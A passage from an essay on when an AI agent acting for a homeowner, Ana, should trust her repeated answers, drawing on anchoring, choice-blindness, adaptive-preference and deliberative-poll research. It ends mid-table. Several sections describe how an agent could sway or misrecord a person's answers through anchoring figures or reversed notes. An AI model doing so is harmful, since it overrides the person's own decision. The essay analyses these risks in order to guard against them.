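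One possible reason is that the students remembered the random price and used it again. But only 41 of the 146 who tried to recall it succeeded, and the anchor affected those who failed about as much. The students might also have been matching the price they had named in the first session. To test this, Yoon and Fong ran a second study with 628 people online. Half of them named no price at first and only said whether they would buy at the random figure. A week later, the anchor had affected their prices as much as everyone else's. Yoon and Fong accept that people must be staying consistent with something, perhaps the yes or no itself or the thoughts that led to it. An opening figure could therefore have a lasting effect on Ana's answers even if she never named a price in reply.

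A third study, with 362 people, included a group that saw no anchor. Yoon and Fong called an anchor low if it was below what three-quarters of that group would pay. People who saw low anchors named prices about $18 lower than the no-anchor group did in the first session, and still about $13 lower a week later. High anchors raised prices by about $5 at first, but that difference had disappeared a week later.

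The low-anchor prices were also steadier, moving about $4 less from one week to the next than the prices of people who had seen no anchor. An agent that deferred only to the steadiest prices would tend to choose answers that a random number had pushed down over answers that nobody had influenced. The gap is partly because Yoon and Fong measured the changes in dollars, and low prices have less room to move. A $4 change is 20% of a $20 price but 10% of a $40 one. The gap might shrink or disappear if the changes were measured as percentages, but an agent that only checks whether two figures are close would still favor the anchored prices.

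These people were buying, but Ana is selling, so her position is more like that of the people who named payments for hearing the noise. For them, the high anchor moved prices while the low one made little difference. We therefore can't assume that low figures, rather than high ones, would have a lasting influence on Ana.

### Doubts about the effect

Some researchers have looked for this kind of anchoring without finding it. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment with consumer products in 2012 and found no effect on any of six items. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List reran a version of the noise experiment and did not reproduce the original result, although according to a later reanalysis, their data were compatible with it.

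To find out why the results differed, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three new experiments on what people would pay and combined them with earlier data. Whether the anchor came from a social security number or a deck of cards made no clear difference, nor did whether people thought they were in a class or an experiment. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, so the anchor accounted for about 7% of the variation in what people would pay. This is smaller than the first study suggested, but too large to ignore. The effect was stronger where the anchors covered more of the range of prices people named. Fudenberg and his colleagues' anchors covered little of that range, which may explain part of their result. This pattern also fits the idea of imprinting, since a number outside the range a person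 would consider can't settle which price within it they choose.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, are more sceptical. They had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to set a price between €0 and €9.90, then asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price. Because people rolled the die themselves, they had little reason to think the price reflected the wine's value. Those who rolled high numbers then asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low numbers for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance.

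Ioannidis and his colleagues also reviewed 19 studies, including their own. They found sizeable effects where the anchor was, or might have seemed, informative, and none where people clearly knew it was random. They put Yoon and Fong's experiments in the first group because the instructions did not rule out a connection between the random number and the real price. They conclude that people are too ready to believe that a worthless number is useful, and that merely seeing a number does not automatically influence them.

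However, the finding of no effect for openly random anchors rests on only two papers, theirs and the one from 2012. A later experiment also went against the explanation. Ioannidis (2023), in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, varied how much people knew about where the anchor came from. He expected that knowing more would weaken the effect, but it strengthened it. The second poetry experiment is harder to classify. Its students knew that the assignment was random, and whether they had considered paying or being paid made a difference, but the size of the sum did not.

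The dispute matters less for an AI agent than for economists. Ana has no reason to think that her agent picks figures at random, so any figure it mentions will seem informative, and both sides expect a figure that seems informative to affect her. If the figure is a fair estimate of what the house would fetch, she is right to take it into account. But a figure the agent copied from an unreliable website or from the buyer's first bid may affect her answers just as strongly.

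### Answers that people never gave

An agent can also influence a repeated answer by misreporting an earlier one. In a 2005 study of choice blindness, psychologists in Sweden asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes handed them the other face as their choice. People often failed to notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred the face they had been handed.

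Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the effect could last. They asked 140 people to mark on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish schools to national control. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. A program had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm their answers, while the other half also had to explain them. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong. A second experiment repeated this with 232 people.

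The participants corrected 48% of the reversed answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Ratings hardly moved for answers the program had not reversed, so the participants were not answering at random. But when people had accepted a reversed answer, their ratings shifted towards it by around 20 points on the 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, 41% of the accepted reversals in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers the program had not reversed.

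Repeating a question can miss a changed answer if the agent compares the new answer with its own notes rather than with what the person first said. Suppose Ana says she wants to keep the house, but the agent records that she wants to sell. Two weeks later it reminds her that she wanted to sell, and she goes along with it. When it asks again the following week, she says "sell", which matches its notes. The agent would count her answer as stable, although a recording of the first conversation would show that she had changed it. An error in a summary could cause this without anyone intending it.

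When people accepted a reversed answer as their own, those who had to explain it shifted about 10 points more than those who only confirmed it. A week later, their shift was still roughly twice as large, at about 20 points against 10. An agent might ask Ana for her reasons to check whether an answer is really hers. But if she doesn't notice the mistake, she will be arguing for an answer she never gave, which may help keep it in place. The agent may also find her reasons convincing, because earlier studies of choice blindness found no differences in meaning or emotion between the reasons people gave for their real choices and for swapped ones.

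We should be cautious about this result. People who had to explain themselves also corrected slightly more of the reversed answers, about 54% against 45% over the two experiments, although this could be chance. Explaining may have helped people with firmer views notice the switch, so that those who accepted it were more easily moved. When we count all the reversed answers, corrected or not, the explainers shifted only about 3 points more, which was not statistically significant. However, if firmness of view were the explanation, we would expect people who had been more confident at the start to be less likely to shift far, and they were not. Spending longer on the explanation made no difference among those who accepted the reversal. The evidence therefore supports a narrower warning, that giving reasons can entrench a planted answer in someone who has already accepted it.

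Strandberg and colleagues do not think their participants were irrational. The participants remembered one answer, had a written record of another, and ended up somewhere between the two. The obvious precaution for an agent is to ask Ana what she wants now, and why, before reading out what she said last time.

The same problem could affect the feedback that developers use to train AI models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of written responses and explained their preferences. On some trials, the experimenters took the response a person had rejected and presented it as the one they had chosen. If annotators accept such switches as often as the Swedish participants did, asking them to justify their ratings is a poor way to check that the ratings are theirs.

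### What the anchor did not move

Stable answers can still tell us something about what people prefer. In the 2003 study with the six products, the social security number strongly affected the prices, but more than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. In a version of the noise experiment with higher stakes, people with high digits asked for $5.76 on average to hear the sound, and those with low digits asked for $3.55. When the participants later ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying a carton of spoiled milk, the anchor had no detectable effect on where they placed it. They seem to have known how unpleasant they found the noise, but they didn't know how much money that was worth.

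Some answers are stable because they reflect an underlying preference. The evidence is that they stayed the same when the anchor changed. Repeating the question with the same anchor could not have shown this.

The way a question is first asked can affect the answer even when the comparison doesn't involve money. Ariely and his colleagues gave 59 people a taste of Gatorade mixed with vinegar, and asked whether they would rather drink a glass of it or listen to the noise. For half of them the noise would last one minute, and for the others three. On average, the first group was then willing to put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second with 162 seconds. People can apparently know which of two things is worse without knowing how much of one they would accept to avoid the other.

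Some of what Ana says about the house is probably of the safer kind. She may firmly prefer her own town to the city, or selling to a family over selling to a developer. But whether this offer makes up for losing her home is a question of amount, and the first figure mentioned could strongly influence her answer.

### Separating the cases

The experimenters detected anchoring by giving different people different first questions. They could not have detected it from any one participant's answers, and their comparison can't be repeated on Ana alone because she can hear the question for the first time only once.

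A second agent that knew nothing of the first conversation would not solve this, because Ana remembers that conversation, or has at least been affected by it. Her agent would do better to start with an open question, such as what she would like to do about the house, and to record her exact words before it mentions a figure or describes the sale. It could then compare her later answers with that first one. This would not remove influences from before the conversation, such as the price a neighbour got last year, and it might not protect her from figures that come up later. Yoon and colleagues asked some participants to recall what they had paid for similar products before showing them an anchor, and the anchor affected them about as much as it affected the others.

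The agent could instead decide at random whether to describe the money or the home first. Ana would still hear only one order, so this could not show whether the order had swayed her, but it would stop the agent, or the company behind it, from always choosing the order that suited it. A developer whose agents put the question to thousands of homeowners could also learn from the results. Suppose 60% of those who hear about the money first say "sell", compared with 45% of those who hear about the home first. Then at least 15% of homeowners would have answered differently if the order had been reversed. The developer could not tell which ones, but it would know that a steady "sell" on this kind of question deserves less trust than it seems to.

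Asking a different kind of question can reveal more about one person. Imprinting seems to affect mainly questions that resemble the first one. The anchor, for example, changed the price people put on the noise but not how they ranked it among other annoyances. An agent could therefore ask Ana to rank her options, or to imagine that the sale has gone through and say whether she would buy the house back for the same sum. The new question must bear on the same decision but differ enough that the first answer doesn't determine the reply, and the agent cannot be sure it has managed both. If the answers agree, that is better evidence than three replies to the same question. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because Slovic's gamblers contradicted themselves when they chose between bets and then priced them, even though no one had planted an answer.

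Suppose that Ana's agent began by asking whether she would sell for 300,000, a figure it had found on a property website. She said yes under both descriptions, and again two weeks later. The agent now asks her to rank four options: selling this year, selling later, letting the house, and staying. If she puts staying first, the agent should tell her that her answers conflict and ask her about it before acting. If she puts selling this year first, and says that she would not buy the house back for 300,000, the agent has good evidence that she wants to sell. It has much less evidence about the price, because the question about buying the house back used the same figure.

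There may be no better price for the agent to find. If Ana would have accepted anything between 280,000 and 350,000, her "yes" to 300,000 can still have authority, just as her arbitrary choice between two equally good removal firms did. But she may have settled on 300,000 because of the website's figure, and she could have kept saying yes to 340,000 just as steadily.

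## Can a stable answer be a settled mistake, and does being informed cure it?

An answer can be wrong even if nobody planted it. Ana could reach a mistaken conclusion about the house on her own, without a stray figure from a website or a misquoted record, then hold to it for years and repeat it whenever the agent asks.

### Three ways to be steadily wrong

Suppose Ana says she wants to sell her house whenever the agent asks. Her answer could still rest on a mistake. She may have noticed cracks in the cellar ten years ago and concluded that the foundations are sinking, when only the plaster has cracked. Or she may be right about the walls but wrong about herself, thinking she longs to be free of the upkeep when tinkering with hinges and gutters is most of what she enjoys in a day. Or she may know both the house and herself well but misjudge what is worth caring about. Perhaps she thinks it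 shameful for one old woman to take up four bedrooms, and gives that more weight than all her friendships in the street.

A false belief can leave the agent with no decision to defer to. If Ana signs a contract of sale thinking it is a request for a valuation, she has not agreed to sell. The cracks are a milder case, because she does mean to sell, but for a false reason. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argues, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks people should warn him and let him choose.

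Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief makes a decision less a person's own. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance does not compromise a patient's autonomy, though many people think this is why doctors must explain risks. Enoch thinks that false beliefs can weaken consent but leaves open how. Ana's agent can act sensibly without settling the question. Ana wants to escape a danger that does not exist, and the agent can tell her so in one sentence. If she still says "sell" after hearing it, the cracks are no longer a reason to doubt her decision.

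Mistakes about oneself are harder to correct with a single sentence. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Her longing is poor evidence of what would be good for her. A friend who saw the trouble coming could plead with her but would have no right to cancel the wedding. The agent could likewise question Ana's forecast that she will be happier without gutters to clean, perhaps by mentioning how often she has described a morning's repairs with pleasure. But it asked her whether to sell, and she has the authority to decide that even if she is wrong about what she will miss.

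If Ana is wrong about what is worth caring about, the agent has less evidence to show her. It may think friendship matters more than an imagined reproach about spare bedrooms, and it may be right. But Ana has weighed both and disagrees, and the decision is about her own house.

### Being entitled to be wrong

A person's authority to decide does not depend on their being right. If the agent had to follow Ana's answers only when they were right, it could work out the right course for itself and her answers would add nothing. People make bad purchases, take unsuitable jobs and move to towns they come to dislike, and we don't usually think their banks or removal firms should have refused to help.

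This reply works best for bad judgments of worth. On Raz's account of authority, the agent's opinion of how Ana ranks friendship against shame is the kind of reason that her decision displaces. The reply works least well for the cracks, because Ana would herself treat the surveyor's report as a reason to think again, and an agent that kept quiet out of respect for her authority would defeat her purpose. A useful check is to imagine how she would react to the correction. She would probably thank the agent for telling her about the plaster, but she might reasonably tell it to mind its own business if it said she ought to care less about what people think.

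Her mistake about the upkeep falls between the two, and how far the reply applies to it depends on why her answer binds the agent. If it binds because she has the last word, being wrong about what she enjoys doesn't weaken it. But if it binds because it expresses her deep commitments, it has a weaker claim when she has misread them. Even then, the agent would need strong evidence that it understands her better than she does. A diary full of cheerful entries about repairs isn't enough, because she may enjoy the work and still be tired of having to do it.

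### Wanting what one can have

People hesitate to defer to some judgments of worth because of how those judgments were formed. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who stops wanting some grapes because he can't reach them. Elster called this an adaptive preference. He regarded such preferences as irrational because an unconscious process produces them, and distinguished them from "character planning", in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get.

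The fox would easily pass a test of stability. He would reject the grapes however they were described, and again two weeks later, because they would still be out of reach. Neither rewording nor delay changes the options that shaped his preference.

Many apparent examples of adaptive preferences are not adaptive. Enoch imagines a teenager whose first choice is to be a composer, her second a philosopher and her third a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent for composing and chooses philosophy. If she still thinks composing would have been better, her preferences have not changed, and she is only taking the best option left. Her preference becomes adaptive if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. The effort an option requires also complicates matters, because a fox who finds that the grapes are reachable but not worth the climb has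 learned something relevant about getting them.

Suppose Ana steadily says "keep". She grew up in a family where daughters looked after anyone who needed care, and as a young woman she wanted to live alone by the sea. Today she says the idea has no appeal. The agent could ask where she would live if her brother had a home of his own and nobody would think worse of her for leaving. If she says "by the sea", she chose "keep" as the best of a poor set of options, and the agent might look for a way to improve them. If she says she would stay anyway, the agent has learned less, because she may have adapted her wishes to the options she had, or she may have come to love the house.

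Martha Nussbaum describes women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, since they knew no other way of living and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were far more discontented and demanded better. Their earlier contentment was stable, but it rested partly on ignorance, which suggests that information can change at least some adaptive preferences.

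Serene Khader objects to treating such people as if they had lost the ability to judge. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change by scrutinising it and living in better conditions. Her definition leaves out Elster's unconscious process and any claim that the person lacks autonomy. Khader thinks such a claim puts the fault in the person when it lies in the deprivation. An essay in The Philosopher similarly argues that defining oppression as a loss of autonomy tends to make poor women look like bad judges of what should happen to them.

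Khader also describes three mistakes outsiders make. They assume that someone making the best of a bad situation wants that situation. They overlook trade-offs between different goods, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused her husband. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. An agent that knows Ana mainly from her letters and bank account could make all of these mistakes. Khader's reviewer is not fully persuaded, and objects that she draws a conclusion about whether people are autonomous from premises about how it is decent to treat them. But those premises may be enough for an agent deciding how to treat Ana.

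Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more directly. He thinks many of them are reasonable to act on, namely those the person endorses on reflection. This view has much in its favor. A woman who once hoped to be a composer but now loves philosophy, and is glad that she does, would gain nothing from a reminder of her earlier ambition. Nearly all our preferences depend partly on what options we had, so a rule that set aside every such preference would leave us with very few.

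But endorsement can adapt too. Enoch describes a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She prefers this, approves of preferring it, and has no conflicting desire. Enoch thinks this harmony shows how deep the oppression goes. He proposes that preferences are less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped them in the right sort of way. He includes "in the right sort of way" to exclude cases like that of a kidnapped man who takes up the piano because there is one in the room. The kidnapping caused his love of the piano, but his playing after his release is still autonomous.

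Injustice can also leave people with preferences that seem entirely their own. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society who prizes self-sufficiency. He can't end the persecution alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and in time comes to value working with others more than succeeding by himself. Oppression shaped that preference, but it would be odd to discount what he now chooses. Pettigrew adds that Enoch's proposal may be circular, because whether a society is unjust can depend on whether it wrongly instilled the preferences it satisfies.

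Pettigrew's later essay, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, looks instead at how pressure shapes a preference. Holt has never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's nagging. Looking after the child changes what Holt notices. Games that once seemed dull become a way to bond, and Holt comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because the preference came from close attention to parenting itself. He contrasts this with someone who becomes self-denying because her family punished every wish of her own, leaving her little room to make up her mind. He also contrasts it with someone who chooses risky surgery because everyone around her taught that a life without work is worthless, so she had few other ideas to draw on.

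Pettigrew's test for Ana is whether decades in the house taught her what living there is like or only taught her not to ask for anything else. Her answers to the agent would be the same either way, however often she repeated them. Her history might show which happened, but an agent that investigates her childhood before letting her keep her house has badly overstepped. Enoch himself warns that finding out which description fits a person may be morally unacceptable, and that taking away the best of someone's bad options without improving the others adds insult to injury. The agent can act on her answer and still tell her about a flat by the sea that she could afford.

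### What a fully informed Ana would want

Giving Ana facts and options, then, respects her more than second-guessing her does. Many philosophers have gone further and adopted the full-information view, which defines a person's good as what that person would want if they knew everything relevant and could vividly imagine each way their life might go. Loeb (1995) traces the view to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection with what could motivate that person, and that our motives are better when we are fully informed.

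Sidgwick discussed such a view in the nineteenth century, and Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith later developed versions of it. Some of these versions explain value or reasons for action rather than well-being. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information, which is in effect a stability test with facts added. Lewis held that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had fully imagined what it would be like. Smith explained reasons for action in terms of what people would want for themselves if they were fully rational.

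Railton's version asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. It does so because the informed person would lack some desires that make sense for the actual one. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. Her fully informed self would not want to look them up, because she would already know them. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. The ideal Ana knows just how the flat by the sea feels in February and has no need to visit it, but she might well advise the actual Ana to go.

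### Can anyone know all her possible lives?

The advisor has to compare the lives open to Ana, but some of them can perhaps be judged only by living them, and living one life can make a person less able to judge another. Sobel, who now defends informed-desire accounts but was one of their main critics in the 1990s, pointed out that nobody could know what each of many possible first kisses would be like, because after one kiss the rest would no longer be first kisses.

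The advisor could avoid this problem by living each life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and then recovering all the memories at once. crazy88 and a co-author describe two problems Sobel found with this. First, suddenly remembering a contented life in a village, after living hundreds of other lives, may be very different from having lived it. Second, the experience might drive the advisor mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could go through this unharmed may be too unlike Ana to speak for her.

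Rosati doubted that the idea of the advisor is even coherent. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her article, explains why by contrasting two kinds of choice. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change one's tastes, but choosing between a life of close sympathy with others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an advisor would have to change personality so completely between the two that she would have no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

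There is also more than one possible advisor. What a fully informed Ana would recommend at forty may differ from what she would recommend at eighty, and it seems arbitrary to let one age decide. The LessWrong post suggests simulating several versions of a person, who would vote and bargain like members of a parliament. The suggestion is meant for Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The post argues that an AI needs only a reasonably good estimate of what they would want, whereas a definition of a person's good has to work in every case. It concedes that no member of the parliament would have lived all the lives being compared.

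For a decision about one house, the better reply is probably to require less than full information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments count against the idea of knowing everything about one's options, but not against the idea of knowing everything one is capable of knowing. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of distress and has taken in the available information.

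### Can facts mislead?

The critics also question Loeb's second intuition, that informed motives are better ones. David Velleman argued, against Brandt, that a fact's effect on someone's desires depends on how she represents it. Ana could learn about her future rent from a table of figures or from a film of an old woman counting coins. Both might be accurate, and although the film is more vivid, it is hard to say which gives the rent its proper influence. If the same information can push her either way depending on the medium, there may be no single answer to what she would want if informed.

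Knowing too much could also make everything seem less worthwhile to Ana. Sobel's last objection in the 1990s was that an advisor who had experienced far better lives might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as people sometimes feel about the prospect of a severe injury. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limits full-information theorists remove from their ideal advisor help shape our capacity to value things. Ana cares about her parents' garden partly because it is the only one she grew up in, and she might feel little about it if she remembered ten thousand childhood gardens.

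Defenders can answer some of this by defining the purpose of the information more strictly. As Sobel now puts it, the advisor needs an accurate sense of what each option would be like to live with, and Lewis and Bernard Williams never required her to know every truth. Seeing the mould behind the wardrobe under a microscope might well put Ana off her bedroom, but it would not tell her what sleeping there is like. The reply works less well against Velleman, because an accurate sense of what paying the rent is like still has to be presented to her in some form.

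### Why should the informed self be in charge?

Even if the advisor is possible and gives clear advice, there is a further objection. David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) questions why theorists who tie a person's good to her desires should prefer hypothetical desires to the ones she has. Sobel reports Enoch's analogy with a watch. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the watch might show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, improving Ana's desires makes sense if they are a way of detecting what is good for her. But these theorists say that her desires make things good for her, so there seems to be no error to correct. Enoch suspects that they turn to hypothetical desires because people's actual desires give implausible results, and he regards that as an ad hoc repair.

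Sobel replies that there is something to get right, but that it is a fact about the options. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best should clean her palate between flavours. This ensures that she is reacting to the ice cream and not to another taste in her mouth, without assuming that one flavour is the correct favourite. Similarly, a desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. If Ana wants to move to a flat by the sea because she thinks it is quiet, but it is above a nightclub, she doesn't want that flat as it really is.

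This seems right about the flat. It explains why information matters without assuming that someone other than Ana knows what is good for her. It also fits ordinary behaviour, since visitors to a town ask locals where to eat without feeling that the advice threatens their independence. Enoch did not concede, and the exchange continued in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Rosati worries about motivation. To understand how a blunt person's remarks hurt her friends, the advisor must be able to feel for them. The blunt person may lack that ability, and so may not care what such an advisor wants for her. In Norlin's comparison, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's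 ideals among her motives. If Ana would like to be kinder than she is, she already has a motive to care what a kinder advisor wants for her.

Whichever of these theories is right, they are about what is good for Ana, and her authority to decide is a separate matter. A fully informed Ana might know that the actual Ana will regret selling her house, but the decision still belongs to the actual Ana. This distinction matters in practice once an AI can estimate what a person would choose if she were informed. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky describes a person who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking that it is water. An AI with a good model of how she decides could replace the false beliefs in the model with true ones, run it again, and see that she would want the water. That is a good reason to hand her a different glass, but a similar prediction about Ana would be a poor reason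 to sell her house when the AI could tell her the facts and ask. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that what people would agree to can matter morally. But when a person can answer for herself, she keeps the final say only if the AI waits for her answer.

### The facts that bear on this sale

The modest version of informedness requires knowing only the material facts about this choice. A fact is material if it could reasonably change the answer of someone with her aims. The cellar's history is material if she is selling because of the cracks. The buyer's taste in wallpaper is not material unless she cares what happens to the rooms.

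Small errors can matter a lot. Suppose Ana is 70 and plans to live on a pension, using the 300,000 from selling her house only to pay rent. She assumes that the sale is untaxed and that a flat costs 900 a month, so she expects the money to last nearly 28 years, until she is 97. But she would owe 30,000 in tax and pay 1,200 a month, so the money would last less than 19 years, until she is 88, even if the rent never rose. She might say "sell" for months while relying on the wrong figures, then change her mind within a minute of seeing the right ones.

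The agent can check her understanding by asking her to explain in her own words what will happen after the sale, where she will live, and what she will be able to undo. Repeating the original question does not test this, and asking "do you understand the tax?" is nearly useless because people say yes. The agent can also change a fact and see whether her answer changes. If she would sell at a rent of 900 and also at a rent of 3,000, either the rent doesn't matter to her or she has not understood it, and a follow-up question should show which. If her answer changes in a way that makes sense, that is a good sign, because it shows that her decision depends on the facts.

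Even someone who can explain every fact can misjudge what she will enjoy, or value things in a way that a harsh upbringing taught her. Some patients with anorexia can state the risks of starvation accurately and still refuse food, so understanding alone does not settle whether to defer. Information corrects false beliefs about the house fairly reliably. For Ana's mistakes about herself, experience, such as a month's trial in a rented flat, helps more than figures do. The agent has no fact that would settle whether shame should outweigh friendship.

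### What happens when people learn more

Deliberative polls give some idea of how much information changes answers that look stable. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised them because he shared Converse's worry that ordinary polls record opinions people barely hold. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then bring participants together, usually for a weekend. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts and politicians from opposing sides, and then answer the original questions again.

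Learning more about an issue can change many people's answers. About 300 people took part in the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994 on the subject of crime. Beforehand, 57% thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime, and afterwards 38% did. The net change of 19 points means that at least 19 in every 100 participants changed their answer after a weekend of learning and discussion. Fishkin and his colleagues have also found that participants who knew most by the end tended to have changed most, which suggests that learning caused some of the change. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interested people may both learn more and be more willing to reconsider.

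People tend to change their minds less about topics they have already thought through. In a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, half of the participants discussed expanding the local airport first and sharing tax revenue between towns second, while the other half took the topics in reverse order. The organisers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had not yet done so. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which residents had argued over for years, and a much larger one on revenue sharing, which few had considered. Ana's decision involves both kinds of topic. Facts about living in the house will probably do little to change her mind, whereas facts about tax, rent and what buyers do with old gardens could change it a good deal.

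It is less clear whether the new opinions last, since organisers usually measure them at the end of the event and less often months later. One exception is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend in 2019. About a year later, participants differed from a comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. These differences do not show that someone who changed her mind about, say, the minimum wage still held the new view a year later.

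If some of the movement does fade, it is not obvious which answer deserves more weight. Ana might say "keep" on the day she studies the figures and drift back to "sell" over the following month. If she has forgotten the tax, her earlier, informed answer is the better guide. If she remembers it and has decided she can live with it, the later answer is better. The agent can find out which by asking her about the tax again before it asks about the house.

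### Someone has to choose the facts

Deliberative polls depend on people agreeing about what counts as a fair briefing. Organisers usually have an advisory group that includes supporters of the competing positions, and each side can object to what the other wants to include or leave out. The organisers still decide who counts as a side. Two accurate briefings on prisons can also prompt different thoughts if one quotes the cost per inmate and the other describes a burglary victim.

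A house sale has no committee, so if Ana's agent informs her, the agent itself decides whether to mention the tax before the sea view, whether her brother's housing is a fact about the sale, and how many possible problems to include. It cannot tell her everything, because the list has no end and she would stop listening. To include only what is material, it needs some idea of what she cares about, which is part of what it was trying to learn.

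The AI can reduce the problem by asking what she wants to know before offering anything, showing her what it left out, and suggesting that she also talk to someone who would rather she stayed. It can also use more than one medium, such as the table of rents and a visit to the flat. She would then be better informed than most people who sell a house. But two careful agents could each give her an accurate account of the material facts, one starting with the stairs she will not manage at 85 and the other with the neighbours who would carry her shopping up them. She might settle firmly on "sell" after the first account and on "keep" after the second.

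## What does an unstable answer show?

Suppose Ana is asked about her house and says "sell" at the start of the month and "keep" two weeks later. An agent that defers only to stable answers would act on neither. That seems sensible if she was answering at random, but if she has thought about it and decided to stay, the agent is ignoring her decision. Her answer could have changed for at least six reasons, and the agent should respond differently to each.

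| Cause | What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Ana was worrying about something else and didn't take in the question | Ask again when she has time |
| No view | She had never thought about selling and answered to be polite | Treat neither reply as a decision, leave things as they are, and offer to go through the options |
| Indifference | She doesn't mind either way | Choose for her, tell her, and stop asking |
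| Ambivalence | She has strong reasons on both sides, and different ones came to mind each time | Raise both sets of reasons together, and look for an option that serves both, such as letting the house for a year |
| Learning her view | Thinking about the question taught her what she wanted | Give the later answer more weight |
| Change of mind | She had decided to sell and has now decided not to | Act on the new decision |

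An agent can rarely tell from two replies which of these happened. If Ana doesn't mind whether she moves in May or June, she loses nothing when the agent picks a month. If she is torn between the house and the money, she will lose something she cares about either way, and she could fairly be angry if the agent chose for her. Yet she might answer "yes", "no" and "yes" in both cases. Causes can also combine, since someone who is torn may be tired as well.

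### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied why people change their answers to moral questions. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how many years of life a transplant would add, how long the patient had waited, how many children depended on the patient, and any violent crimes.

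The study had up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, these 404 people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were more divided between the two. They also changed their answers more often when the priorities implied by their other choices favoured the two patients almost equally.

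*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study by some of the same researchers, suggests that haste was not the main cause. It covered 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions. On controversial comparisons, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger experiment, they changed them 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, spending 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one comparison.

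A close call is consistent with either indifference or ambivalence. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care about the outcome even if the person choosing is indifferent. The same caution applies to an agent that chooses for Ana when she doesn't mind. If her brother would have nowhere to sleep in May, the agent should tell her before it picks a month.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people made their choices. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the choices from the facts about the patients. They then measured how well each session's model agreed with the next session's. They split people at the midpoint on each measure, which gave four groups.

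| Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
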